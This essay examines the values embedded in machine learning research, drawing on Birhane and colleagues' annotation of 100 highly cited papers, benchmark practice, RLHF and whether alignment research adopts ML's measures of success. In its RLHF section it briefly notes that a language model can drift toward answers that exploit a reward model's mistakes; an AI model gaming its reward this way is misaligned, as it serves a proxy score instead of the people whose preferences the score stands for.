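# The values built into machine learning research, and whether alignment research inherits them

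## Research values, benchmarks and alignment

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn tasks from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. Alignment research is a younger field that aims to make AI systems act as people intend or in keeping with human values. Researchers in both fields rely heavily on peer review and test scores to decide which work is good.

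A well-known example from machine learning is *Attention Is All You Need*, by Vaswani, Shazeer, Parmar and colleagues, which the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) accepted in 2017. The paper introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, and tested it on translation. Its abstract reports a score of 27.5 BLEU on a standard English-to-German test, more than one point above the previous best, and 41.1 on English-to-French. BLEU measures how far a machine's wording overlaps with a human translator's. NIPS (2017) published the three reviews. One reviewer listed the paper's main advantages and strengths as shorter training time, a novel architecture and a new best score. Another called it "a clear accept" and had spent a lot of time rebuilding the system to check it. The complaints concerned matters such as missing definitions and significance tests. Only one reviewer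 mentions the paper's likely impact, and only on the field of natural language processing. None of them discusses who would use better machine translation or for what.

The paper turned out to be at least as important as the reviewers thought, and a paper on a translation method is not an obvious place to discuss harm. But the reviews are a small piece of evidence about which properties count in a paper's favor.

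### What a research value is

In one common philosophical sense, a value is a property that people consider desirable for a particular kind of thing. Speed, for example, is desirable in an antelope but irrelevant in a knife. A research value is a property that a field treats as desirable in its work, such as accuracy, speed or benefit to society. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021; final version 2022) uses this definition to study 100 highly cited machine learning papers.

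Measuring a property is different from judging whether it is the right property to value. A BLEU score, for example, ranks translation systems by how much their output overlaps with a reference translation, but it doesn't show how much that overlap matters.

In *Values in Science*, Elliott and Korf identify four uses of the word "value" in the philosophy of science: criteria for making choices, causal factors that influence scientists, beliefs about what is desirable, and the desirable things themselves. These uses overlap but call for different evidence. The first is the most practical for describing a whole field because, as Elliott and Korf point out, an institution can set criteria that its members do not believe in. Findings about a field's criteria therefore do not establish what its members care about. For example, a reviewer may worry a great deal about surveillance and still grade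 a face-recognition paper on its accuracy, because that is how the conference grades papers.

A stated value is one that a paper praises or appeals to. Its operationalization is the measurement or procedure that stands in for that value in practice. The abstract of "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) describes the new models as superior in quality. Quality is the stated value, and BLEU is the operationalization. The same stated value can have several operationalizations. "Efficient" may mean that a method needs less data, energy, memory or time, so two papers that both praise efficiency may have measured different things.

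The choice of operationalization is easy to miss when everyone makes the same one. Birhane and colleagues found that the papers in their sample consistently, and without discussion, measure "performance" as correctness averaged over individual predictions, each weighted equally. A speech recognizer that transcribes 95 of 100 clips correctly therefore scores 95 percent whether the five failures are scattered at random or all come from the only speaker with a strong regional accent. Someone who cared about the worst-served speaker would need a different average.

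### Cognitive and social values

Philosophers usually sort the values at work in science into two groups. Cognitive values include accuracy, scope, simplicity and fit with other accepted theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, philosophers treat these as signs that a theory is true, and so as reasons to prefer it. But these values can conflict. A researcher fitting a curve to data can often choose between a complicated function that passes close to every point and a simple one that misses some, and no formula determines how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. Social values, which the Encyclopedia calls "contextual", are moral, political and personal values such as justice, equality, people's welfare and the protection of nature.

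According to the long-standing value-free ideal, only cognitive values should guide scientific reasoning. The Encyclopedia separates four stages of research: choosing a problem, gathering evidence, accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, and applying the result. The ideal covers only the middle two. Almost everyone agrees that social interests affect which problems scientists choose and how people later use the results. Scholars have long disputed whether even the middle stages can be kept free of other values. But a field that never mentions social need when explaining its choice of problems cannot cite the ideal as its reason, because the ideal does not apply at that stage.

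Machine learning fits the scheme imperfectly. Accuracy is on both lists, and the field's interest in methods that generalize, meaning that they work on new data or new tasks, is close to what philosophers call scope. Short training time makes a method more useful as a tool, and machine learning is in large part the building of tools, but it is not evidence that anything is true. "Technical values" is a convenient name for the whole collection, as long as readers don't assume without checking that technical values are neutral.

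### Benchmarks and leaderboards

Machine learning researchers turn technical values into numbers mainly through benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare models or methods. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, add that community standards define the scoring rule, so a benchmark is partly an agreement among researchers about what to count.

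Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list four components of a classic benchmark: a learning problem, a dataset split into a training set and a test set, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Their example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, where the problem is to identify the digit in each image. Researchers build a model from the training images in any way they like, then run it on the test images, which are new to it, and calculate the share it gets right. They test on separate images because a model could score perfectly on the training images by memorizing them. The best methods now reach about 99.87 percent on MNIST, or roughly 13 mistakes in 10,000 images, and researchers regard it as solved.

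Freiesleben and Zezulka show that such a score estimates how often the model would err on new items of the same sort, provided that the test items played no part in building the model, are independent draws from a single source, and are numerous enough. Concluding from "99.87 percent on MNIST" that "this program can read handwriting" requires further assumptions.

A leaderboard is a public ranking of models or methods by benchmark score. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes the version used in competitions. Every team has the training set, but the organizers keep a second set, the holdout, private. Teams can submit models repeatedly and see their score on the same holdout each time, and the leaderboard ranks teams by their best result so far. In everyday research, the test set is often public. Moritz Hardt, who studies benchmarks, writes in an essay for the Max Planck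 Institute for Intelligent Systems that the statistical prescription was to lock test sets in a vault, but practitioners put them on the internet.

The practice has an administrative origin. Early AI researchers promised a great deal. In 1966, for example, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build "a significant portion of a visual system". After years of disappointment and budget cuts, staff at DARPA, the American defense research agency that funded much of this work, needed a way to tell whether projects were making progress. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that in the late 1980s the agency adopted the Common Task Framework, under which researchers worked on a concrete problem with shared data and the agency scored the results on data they had not seen.

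Benchmarks began as a tool for funding decisions and became the working method of machine learning. Freiesleben and Zezulka, borrowing a phrase from Hardt, call them the field's "iron rule" because the case for a new algorithm now depends largely on beating the state of the art on a relevant benchmark. Birhane and colleagues note that some reviewers consider such a result a noteworthy or even necessary contribution. Hardt accepts most criticisms of benchmarks, including that they narrow research and invite gaming, but still argues that climbing leaderboards has been the main way the field advances.

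Benchmarks for language models often depart from the classic form. The models train on huge collections of web text, so an outsider usually cannot tell whether the test questions were in a model's training data. Many current benchmarks also have no training set of their own. MMLU, for instance, is a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and any model that accepts text questions can be tested on it. According to Hardt, chief executives now report their company's MMLU score to shareholders.

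### Alignment research and preference data

The worry behind alignment research is older than the name. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. What a system should be aligned with is less settled. The same paper repeats the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of possible answers: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. These can easily conflict. A chatbot that writes out a crash diet on request has followed an instruction and probably satisfied a preference, but it may have damaged the user's interests.

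In practice, most researchers define alignment by something they can observe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that scientists do not yet know what goals or values, if any, current systems have, so much of the research uses the definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a still narrower definition, also in use, under which a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. Getting a model to make up fewer facts then counts as alignment. Under this definition, aligning a model and making it more capable are the same job, so it would not be surprising if alignment researchers used machine learning's measures of success. Their use of these measures would need more explanation under a more demanding definition of alignment.

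The best-known alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It is worth following in some detail, because it turns something as loose as human preference into a number that a computer can maximize. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, set out the usual sequence:

1. Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict the next word in a vast body of text. They train it further on good examples of questions with answers, so that it replies to a question instead of merely continuing the text.
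2. People look at two answers to the same question and mark the better one. The results are preference data: records of which of two model answers a person, or in some projects another model, judged better.
3. Developers use these records to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
4. The language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

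The second step uses comparisons because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu and colleagues reproduce a pair of answers to a question about whether the model knows who the South African president is. One answer is just "Jacob Zuma". The person comparing them preferred the other, which names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source.

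The third step usually rests on a simple formula. If the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), then

probability that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 73 percent, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as likely as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so a high reward means that an option is better than the alternatives, not that it is good in an absolute sense.

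In the terms introduced above, human preference is the stated value and the reward score is its operationalization, which loses some information about the preference. The record for the South African question shows which answer won, but not whether the person liked the correct name, the caution or the greater length, and a reward model may learn to reward any of these. Developers know the score is an imperfect stand-in, so in the fourth step they normally add a penalty that keeps the language model close to where it started. Otherwise, it can drift toward answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

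RLHF is also part of ordinary product development. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey, credits the method with much of ChatGPT's success. Lambert now treats it as one part of a longer process called post-training, alongside newer methods that reward a model for answers a program can check, as in mathematics. Early uses of RLHF included making models harmless as well as helpful, and it also tends to raise capability a little. The kind of human judgment used to train a model can also be used to rank it against its competitors. On the Arena platform, users compare the answers of two anonymous models, and their preferences feed a leaderboard.

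Alignment research can use machine learning's datasets, learned scores and public rankings, but its purpose is different. Machine learning's purpose can be described as building systems that do more, and do it better. Alignment research exists because people fear that such systems will do damage. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) notes that some people in the AI safety community fear that rogue language models could kill most of humanity, and that governments have begun to fund alignment work, including a £15 million British government project. Given this concern about harm, alignment researchers might be expected to value a paper more for the harm it makes less likely than for a point gained on a standard test. Do they, or do they judge their work by machine learning's standards?

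## What highly cited machine learning papers prize

Birhane and colleagues give the most thorough description of machine learning's standards. Their team of six spent more than a year on 100 papers, reading them sentence by sentence. This method is unusual in a field where researchers prefer large samples and automatic scoring, and people can easily read more into the resulting numbers than they support.

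### How the team found the values

The team took the most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The last two years were the newest available when the work began, and the team included the first two to avoid mistaking a passing fashion for a lasting priority. Acceptance at these conferences matters a lot to researchers' careers, so authors write to please reviewers, and page limits force them to choose what to emphasize. Citations show which papers the community took up. Qualitative researchers call this approach purposive sampling because they pick the documents likely to be most informative, accepting that the result is not a random cross-section.

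The team read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper, more than 3,500 sentences in total. They recorded which values each sentence appeals to, how far each paper connects its project to a societal need, whether it discusses possible harm, and who employed and funded its authors.

The team built its list of values while reading the papers. It started with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature, so that the readers would notice these if they appeared. The readers then worked through ten randomly chosen papers, adding a value whenever a sentence praised something not yet on the list, and discussed each case until everyone agreed. They went through the remaining papers in the same way. The list grew to 75 values, which the team reduced to 59 by merging near-synonyms.

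One annotated sentence, from a paper on a technical problem about matrices, includes the words "we propose a simple and fast algorithm" and adds that the algorithm finds the right solution under a stated mathematical condition. The annotators labeled the sentence with novelty, simplicity and "fast", presumably choosing novelty because "we propose" announces something new. The merged list counts "fast" as efficiency, so this one sentence is enough to class the paper as valuing both novelty and efficiency. Another reader might have added "theoretical guarantees", which is also on the list and seems to fit the second half of the sentence.

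The labels record which values authors appeal to, whether or not their work achieves them. For example, the label "generalization" is applied to a sentence in which the authors concede that they do not study results on test data.

### The counts

These are the six most common values:

| Value | Share of papers | Labels merged into it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 96% | performance, accuracy, state-of-the-art results |
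| Generalization | 89% | generalization, small gap between training and test results, flexibility |
| Building on past work | 88% | building on classic work, building on recent work |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% | none |
| Efficiency | 84% | efficiency, speed, low cost, shorter training, savings of data, labels, energy or memory |
| Novelty | 77% | none |

A paper counts toward a percentage if it appeals to the value at all. The 96 percent therefore shows that nearly every paper appeals to performance, but not how much weight papers give it relative to other values. Merging values also affects their ranking. A paper can qualify for efficiency in eight ways but for novelty in only one, so it matters little whether efficiency or quantitative evidence ranks higher.

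None of the 100 papers mentions autonomy, justice or respect for persons. This absence is stronger evidence than usual because the annotators were looking for these values from the start. They may even have applied ethical labels generously. The appendix prints 100 randomly chosen sentences with their labels, and two are labeled "beneficence", the ethical principle of doing good. One introduces the benefits of a type of equation solver, and the other is about a training strategy that helps most on the test set.

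For societal need and possible harm, the team gave each paper a score on a four-step scale:

| Step | Societal need | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not mentioned: 68% | not mentioned: 98% |
| 2 | stated, but no justification of the link: 17% | mentioned, not discussed: 1% |
| 3 | stated and somewhat justified: 11% | discussed: 1% |
| 4 | stated and rigorously justified: 4% | discussion deepens understanding of the harm: 0% |

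To reach the top step, a discussion only had to be as detailed as the ones authors normally give to technical implications, even if the annotators found the argument unconvincing. One paper that reached it, *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, is about a harm and is the only paper in the sample that discusses negative potential. Only one other paper, which introduces the language benchmark SuperGLUE, mentions harm at all. The sample also includes papers on identifying people in images, swapping faces and synthesizing video, but none of these mentions surveillance or deepfakes.

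Papers that name a societal need usually do so in the introduction and do not return to it. Birhane and colleagues note that almost no paper argues for the link to that need as rigorously as the field expects for a technical claim. The appendix lists every paper's score, and the totals differ slightly from the table, with 71 papers at the lowest level for societal need and three at the highest, but the difference is too small to affect any conclusion here.

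### How far the annotators agreed

Two annotators labeled each of 40 papers, which allowed the team to measure agreement. On whether a sentence expresses a given value, the pairs agreed 87 percent of the time. That sounds better than it is, because most sentences lack most values. Two people who each tick "novelty" for one sentence in ten, entirely at random, will still agree on 82 percent of sentences. The kappa statistic corrects for this:

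kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 when annotators agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. For the set of values in each paper, it was 0.45, which the team calls moderate. A weighted version, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones, was 0.60 for the scale of societal need and 0.79 for the scale of possible harm. The team also checked whether different annotators would rank the values by frequency in the same order. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.80.

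A kappa of 0.45 is too low to treat the labels of any single paper as settled, or to rely on a gap of a few points between two values. The ranking is more reliable, since errors about individual papers can partly cancel out in a total. It seems safe to say that performance and generalization come near the top and ethical values near the bottom. The distinction between "somewhat" and "rigorously" justified societal need is unclear, so the combined 15 percent is a better figure to quote than the 4 percent. The 0.79 for possible harm depends on a handful of papers, because nearly all the others got the same score, although it is fairly easy to judge whether a text mentions harm at all.

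Agreement among the annotators doesn't show that outsiders would agree with them. The annotators were also the authors, had built the list of values together, and openly set out to challenge the idea that machine learning is neutral. They expect other researchers would draw up a somewhat different list but still find the same values at the top. They have published all their annotations, so skeptics can check them.

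### Ties to industry

The study records whether a paper has an author who works for a company and, separately, whether it has any tie to a company, through an author or funding. The figures for these two measures often get mixed up. "Big Tech" here means a list of 15 firms that includes Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

| Measure | 2008/09 | 2018/19 |
|---|---|---|
| Author at any company | 24% | 55% |
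| Author at or funding from any company | 45% | 79% |
| Author at a Big Tech firm | 13% | 47% |
| Author at or funding from a Big Tech firm | 21% | 66% |

So "nearly half of the top papers had a Big Tech author" and "two thirds had a Big Tech tie" are both correct. Over the same decade, the share of papers with a university tie fell to 81 percent, about the same as the share with a company tie. Birhane and colleagues connect this to their wider argument that the field's values, as researchers currently define them, concentrate power. The percentages show who wrote and paid for the papers, but not that company money changed what the papers praise, and the team credits that causal argument to other scholars.

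### What silence shows

Sixty-eight of the papers never mention a societal need. The study does not support the conclusion that the researchers who wrote them don't care about one, and there is decent evidence against it.

Bhatt, August and Antoniak (2025), in *Research Borderlands*, surveyed 78 researchers and interviewed ten who write for more than one field. They asked each interviewee to bring at least two versions of the same paper's introduction, written for different communities. Nine of the ten said that moving a paper to another community means reframing its contributions. One said that a certain way of writing makes a paper with the same results much more likely to be accepted. Another said that communities differ over which part of a paper is its value and which part is a bonus. In such cases the stated values change while the authors and findings stay the same, so the stated values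 can't be a direct reading of what the authors care about. Ten interviews is a small sample, and people who write for several fields may be unusually alert to this. But surveys of AI researchers are consistent with it. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, cite several in which researchers consistently say that ethical development matters and that the risks concern them.

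This weakens the study less than one might think. Birhane and colleagues chose conference papers because authors write them to win approval. The researchers describe their results as the values that authors believe the community holds. The finding remains valid because it concerns the field's criteria rather than its members' private beliefs.

The objection that societal needs are irrelevant to many papers seems harder to answer. One paper in the sample gives a fast method for projecting a vector onto a particular geometric shape. It would be odd to demand a paragraph on society there, and plenty of the other papers are nearly as abstract. NeurIPS now tells authors in a checklist that it expects many papers to be foundational and not tied to particular applications. The checklist is reproduced in *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark paper about tables that contain text. Nobody has worked out what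 share of papers *ought* to mention a societal need, so the 68 percent is not a failure rate. The objection doesn't excuse the papers on face-swapping or on identifying people in images, though, because their applications are obvious and other researchers had already studied the harms. There are only a few such papers, but they are the best evidence that the omission is a habit of the field and not simply a result of its subject matter.

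### Whether the most cited papers stand for the field

Highly cited papers had company authors more often than ordinary ones. In the study, 55 percent of the top-cited papers from 2018 and 2019 had one. For comparison, Birhane and colleagues cite an automated count that found company authors on 30 percent of all ICML papers and 35 percent of all NeurIPS papers in 2019. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports a similar pattern for papers funded by large technology companies.

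Papers also tend to be cited more when other researchers can reuse what they present. The sample includes PyTorch, a software library that much of the field uses, along with SuperGLUE and several general-purpose training methods. Other researchers have much less reason to cite a system built for one hospital. The sample therefore probably leans toward general methods and away from applied work, where researchers have more reason to explain who needs it. If so, 68 percent is too high for the average machine learning paper. It may still be about right for the papers that newcomers read and imitate, which is closer to what the team wanted to know.

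The team also used its annotations to train simple classifiers, programs that decide from the words in a sentence whether it expresses a given value, and ran them on all NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008 to 2020. The relative frequencies were broadly similar to those in the hand-annotated sample, but the team advised readers to be highly skeptical of this result. The classifiers scored poorly on F1, a measure that combines the share of flagged sentences that do express the value with the share of sentences expressing the value that get flagged. A perfect classifier scores 1, but the scores for most values were around 0.5 or less. "Unifying ideas", a fairly common value, scored 0. Values related to performance scored above 0.75, because authors express them in a few words such as "accurate" and "errors". Automatic annotation thus misses values that authors express indirectly, which biases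 any count toward the technical values that the study found most common.

*Critical Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, an empirical study of papers from recent high-profile conferences, gives some additional support. It examines how researchers evaluate their models, whereas Birhane and colleagues examined what authors praise. It concludes that evaluations frequently cover only a narrow range of predictive behavior.

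### A count across computer science

Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, took automation much further. They collected 226,600 abstracts published from 2013 to 2022 in 86 venues across 32 subfields. Three of the researchers read 100 abstracts and settled on ten values: performance, novelty, efficiency, generalizability, openness, simplicity, understanding, usability, integrity (fairness, bias, privacy and ethics) and societal implications. Two researchers then labeled 1,032 sentences and agreed on final labels for each. The team used part of these data to build a list of words and phrases that indicate each value.

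The lists reached F1 scores between 0.71 and 0.88 on sentences set aside for testing, and beat a prompted language model on at least five of the ten values. Most scores in the 2022 experiment were much lower, but I don't think the two results conflict.

The 2022 classifiers had to distinguish dozens of values, many of them rare. Jiang and colleagues looked for ten broad values, which they chose because they were common in abstracts. They found that authors usually express even these indirectly, for example by writing "propose a technique" to mean that something is new. A good phrase list can catch stock wordings like that, but it can't detect a value that nobody put on the list. Abstracts also leave out most of what a paper's introduction and discussion contain.

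The two studies agree where they overlap. Abstracts in AI-related subfields such as computer vision highlight performance, generalizability and novelty, which are all among the top six values in the 2022 count.

The larger study, by Bhatt and colleagues, also compared machine learning with other fields, which the smaller one did not. It looked for the same ten values in the introductions of papers from 11 computer science communities, and compared each community's mix of values with the average of the others. On a scale where 1 means an identical mix, machine learning scored 0.88 and language processing 0.97. Researchers in computer architecture and operating systems also emphasize efficiency and performance. Those in human-computer interaction, computational biology and the ethics of computing mention openness more often, and novelty, efficiency and simplicity less. Some of the values that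 seem characteristic of machine learning are therefore common to much of computer science. The measure is coarse, but it is a reason not to treat an emphasis on performance and novelty in alignment papers as sufficient evidence that those values came from machine learning.

Jiang and colleagues found that seven of the ten values became more common in the abstracts of AI-related subfields between 2013 and 2022. Abstracts in theoretical computer science mentioned simplicity less over time, and those in traditional systems research showed no notable trend. Because seven values rose together, it is hard to read the change as one priority replacing another. The team thinks AI researchers learned to spell out the merits of their work more clearly, but the counts also fit a less flattering explanation, that abstracts became more promotional.

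### Papers since 2020

The newest papers in the 2022 study predate ChatGPT and most of the public argument about AI. No one seems to have repeated the full annotation on the top NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2020 onward, so there is only indirect evidence about whether the findings still hold.

The 98 percent figure for possible harm is the most likely to be out of date, because NeurIPS has asked authors about negative impacts since 2020. The figures on societal need may be less out of date, since they hardly changed over the ten years the sample covers. By the appendix's scores, seven of the 47 older papers at least somewhat justify a link to a societal need, compared with five of the 53 from 2018 and 2019.

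Markus and colleagues cover the later period with a much larger and less selective sample. They gathered 101,919 papers from 2014 to 2024 in four AI-related categories of the preprint server arXiv, had a language model extract each paper's main research question, and used a classifier to decide whether the question was societal. The classifier labeled the question societal in 12 percent of papers. The share of societal content went up and down over the decade without a clear trend, but the proportion of societal sentences written by teams made up only of computer scientists rose from 49 percent in 2014 to 71 percent in 2024.

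The 12 percent is not comparable with the 2022 figures, because a paper can mention a societal need without making it the main question. The count is also generous, because one of the four categories is "Computers and Society" and the classifier's societal topics include medical imaging and translation. Even so, a wholesale turn toward social questions after 2020 should have appeared in data like these, and it did not.

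Other researchers have adapted the method to study what authors in a single subfield say their work is for. Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023), in *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, studied 100 highly cited papers on automated fact-checking. Most state a social aim, with 82 presenting their work as a way to limit misinformation, but 56 percent are vague about how that would happen. The most common pattern is to build a system that flags suspect claims without saying what anyone should do with them. A platform could delete a flagged claim, attach a warning or pass it to a journalist, with quite different effects. Among papers that aim to replace professional fact-checkers, 81 percent rely on classifying claims and only 31 percent retrieve evidence, although finding and explaining evidence is most of what fact-checkers do.

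In *Social Good or Scientific Curiosity?*, Chamoun, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) automated this analysis and applied it to 102 fact-checking papers from 2023 and 2024. The share proposing full automation was 7.8 percent, down from 22 percent in the earlier study, while the share meant to assist human fact-checkers rose from 18 to 27.5 percent. These changes seem to bring the research closer to what users need, though the team also reports a rise in vague goals. The earlier figures come from human labels and the newer ones from machine labels, which overlapped with human labels by only about 35 percent on test papers. The drop in full automation is probably too large to be explained by labeling errors alone, but the smaller shifts may not be.

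The most recent such study, *Beyond Good Intentions* (Ousidhoum, Zambare and Abdalla, 2026), examined 100 papers on multilingual language technology and on languages with little digital text. Serving communities is a stated goal in 55 percent of them and reducing inequality in 48 percent. The team searched for papers partly with words such as "revival" and "decolonization", so these shares are weak evidence about language research in general. More telling, 42 percent of the papers rely on weak support, such as anecdotes, unsubstantiated threats, self-citation, or broad claims of community benefit with little connection to the technical work. Their authors often assume that social benefit will follow naturally once a dataset or benchmark exists.

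Fact-checking and neglected languages lend themselves to claims of social purpose, and papers on these subjects make such claims. Many of the papers have moved from the first step of the 2022 scale to the second, because they name a need but don't show how the work would meet it. An author who reports a gain in accuracy has to show the test, the baseline and the margin, but reviewers in these subfields have evidently been willing to accept much less evidence for a claim about helping a community.

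## How technical values carry social choices

A demand for a test, a baseline and a margin looks like a demand for plain facts. Birhane and colleagues argue that it involves more than that. In their view, the usual ways of measuring performance, generalization, efficiency and novelty favor some people over others and help to concentrate power. It helps to separate three claims, from weakest to strongest:

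- Values guide which problems researchers choose.
- Values enter the measures researchers use to judge results.
- Those measures concentrate power among people and companies that already have it.

Johnson notes in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that even defenders of the value-free ideal accept the claim about problems. The claim about measures is more contentious, but simple arithmetic resolves much of the dispute.

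### Performance

The usual measure of performance, a plain average over test items, gives the most weight to whichever group supplies the most items. Suppose that 95 percent of the items in a speech recognition test come from speakers of dialect A and 5 percent from speakers of dialect B, and that two models score as follows:

| | Group A | Group B | Plain average | Equal weight per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
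| Model 1 | 98% | 60% | 96.1% | 79% |
| Model 2 | 95% | 90% | 94.75% | 92.5% |

Model 1 wins on the plain average, because 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 60 = 96.1. Model 2 wins easily if each group counts for half. If group B carries a share w of the total weight, Model 1 scores 98 − 38w and Model 2 scores 95 − 5w. The two tie when w is 1/11, or about 9 percent, so the winner depends on whether group B deserves more or less weight than that. Test designers decide this, often without noticing, when they choose how many recordings to collect from each group.

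A good argument for the plain average is that, if the test items mirror real use, it predicts how many mistakes the system will make. Over 10,000 uses, Model 1 makes 390 mistakes and Model 2 makes 525. Weighting the groups equally treats one mistake on a speaker from group B as seriously as 19 mistakes on speakers from group A, and one can fairly ask what justifies that. But choosing Model 1 means accepting 200 mistakes in the 500 uses by group B, when Model 2 would make 50. Whether sparing group B those 150 mistakes is worth 285 extra mistakes for group A is a moral question. Reporting a separate score for each group would at least let readers see this tradeoff.

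Birhane and colleagues point out that fairness researchers have studied many alternatives to the plain average, yet none of the influential papers in the sample discusses them. Authors also use "progress" and "improvement" as synonyms for higher accuracy. But the team did not rescore any models, so the study doesn't show how often a different weighting would change which model ranks first on a real benchmark.

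### Generalization

Researchers usually show that a model generalizes by reporting good results on several datasets, but Birhane and colleagues found that papers rarely explain why those datasets were chosen. A speech recognizer that works on audiobooks, news broadcasts and lectures may seem to generalize, although all three consist mostly of people speaking clearly into good microphones. By choosing the test datasets, researchers also decide whose circumstances count as general.

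Researchers can leave such assumptions unexamined for years. According to a 2019 computer vision paper, modern vision research implicitly assumed that models that do better on ImageNet, a database of more than 14 million labeled images, also do better on other visual tasks, but nobody had tested this assumption systematically. Dotan and Milli (2019) quote the paper in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*.

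Generalization also requires the future to resemble the past. A model trained on a company's old hiring decisions might predict next year's accurately and repeat the same prejudices. Critics therefore propose valuing context, which means judging a system by how well it serves a particular setting and accepting that some settings need a different tool, or none.

That proposal has a drawback. A small clinic with few records cannot train its own model, so it needs methods developed elsewhere to work on its own data. Researchers also can't test every domain, so they have to choose some. These are good reasons to keep generalization as a value, but authors should still explain their choice of domains, which would take a paragraph.

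### Efficiency

An efficient method can be used to consume fewer resources or to build larger systems. In the 2022 study, 84 papers appeal to efficiency, but only 15 percent of those, or about 13, value needing few resources. Authors more often present efficiency as a way to scale up. One annotated sentence praises a system that uses a single machine's resources more efficiently and also "scales to thousands of machines". None of the papers offers evidence that efficiency helps communities with few resources or reduces carbon emissions.

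Birhane and colleagues compare this with the Jevons paradox, the observation that people often use more of a resource in total once they can use it more efficiently. Suppose a new method halves the computation needed to train a model of a given size. A laboratory could use less computation, or use the same amount to train a model about twice as large. If larger models get better scores, and better scores bring publications and customers, it will probably train the larger model and save no computation. If the results also attract new investment, total consumption rises.

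Economists call this a rebound effect, and its size depends on how strongly demand responds to cost. In a simple model, the cost of training is proportional to the resources it uses, and demand for training is proportional to (cost)^−e, where a larger e means a stronger response. Halving the resources needed per unit of training then multiplies total resource use by 2^(e−1). Total use falls by 29 percent if e is 0.5, stays the same if e is 1, and rises by 41 percent if e is 1.5.

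Dotan and Milli cite OpenAI's estimate that the computation used to train leading systems doubled about every two years before 2012 and about every three and a half months afterward. A strong rebound effect, in which greater efficiency leads to more total use, would produce this kind of growth. But companies had other reasons to spend more, so the trend doesn't show that efficiency caused it.

"Green AI," a paper from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, recommends instead reporting accuracy as a function of the computation used. Readers could then distinguish a one-point gain achieved with the same amount of computation from one that took a hundred times as much.

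Birhane and colleagues go further and argue that the pursuit of efficiency makes models less accessible to people without resources. This argument is weaker, because the same savings that let a rich laboratory train a larger model also let a student train last year's model on a cheap machine. Total use and access can both grow, and only data on who can afford which models would show whether they have.

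### Novelty

In the annotated papers, a novel contribution mostly means a new method or theoretical result. Very few authors promote their work for applying an existing method to a new area, and they rarely criticize the datasets or goals of earlier research. According to Birhane and colleagues, the field does not treat work that criticizes or repairs harmful datasets as novel, while it pressures researchers to keep testing on those datasets.

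Some of these datasets need correcting. LaCroix and Luccioni cite a finding that several of the most commonly used ones have labeling errors in an average of 3.3 percent of items, and up to 10 percent in the worst cases. The two speech models above were only 1.35 points apart on the plain average, so errors on that scale could affect which one scores higher. ImageNet's categories come from a word hierarchy of the 1980s and include labels such as "harlot". LaCroix and Luccioni also object to a popular exercise in which programmers predict who survived the Titanic. Sex and ticket price largely determine the answer, and people have used the task in hundreds of tutorials and studies, often without considering the inequality behind it.

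The field could give a corrected dataset, or proof that a benchmark misleads, the same credit as a new method. But keeping old datasets makes results comparable. If researchers revised a test every year, it would be hard to compare a 2019 model with one from 2009. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that many academic fields prize novelty. Researchers also publish critiques of datasets, and LaCroix and Luccioni cite many of them. It is hard to judge from the most cited papers at two conferences whether such critiques get less credit than they deserve, because a sample chosen by citations leaves out work the field overlooked.

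### Why shared criteria leave room for choice

The speech recognition example has a close parallel in the history of chemistry. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, Kuhn lists five characteristics of a good scientific theory: accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity, and fruitfulness in leading to new findings. He thought these were the right criteria, but that scientists who shared them could still reasonably disagree. The oxygen theory of combustion explained the weights of substances in chemical reactions. Its rival, the phlogiston theory, explained why metals resemble each other more than the ores they come from. Each theory was more accurate in one area, and chemists had to decide which area mattered more.

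A single criterion, such as simplicity, can also have several meanings. Copernicus's system was simpler than Ptolemy's in that it needed one circle per planet, rather than two, to explain the broad pattern of planetary motion. But calculating where a planet would be on a given night took about as much work in either system.

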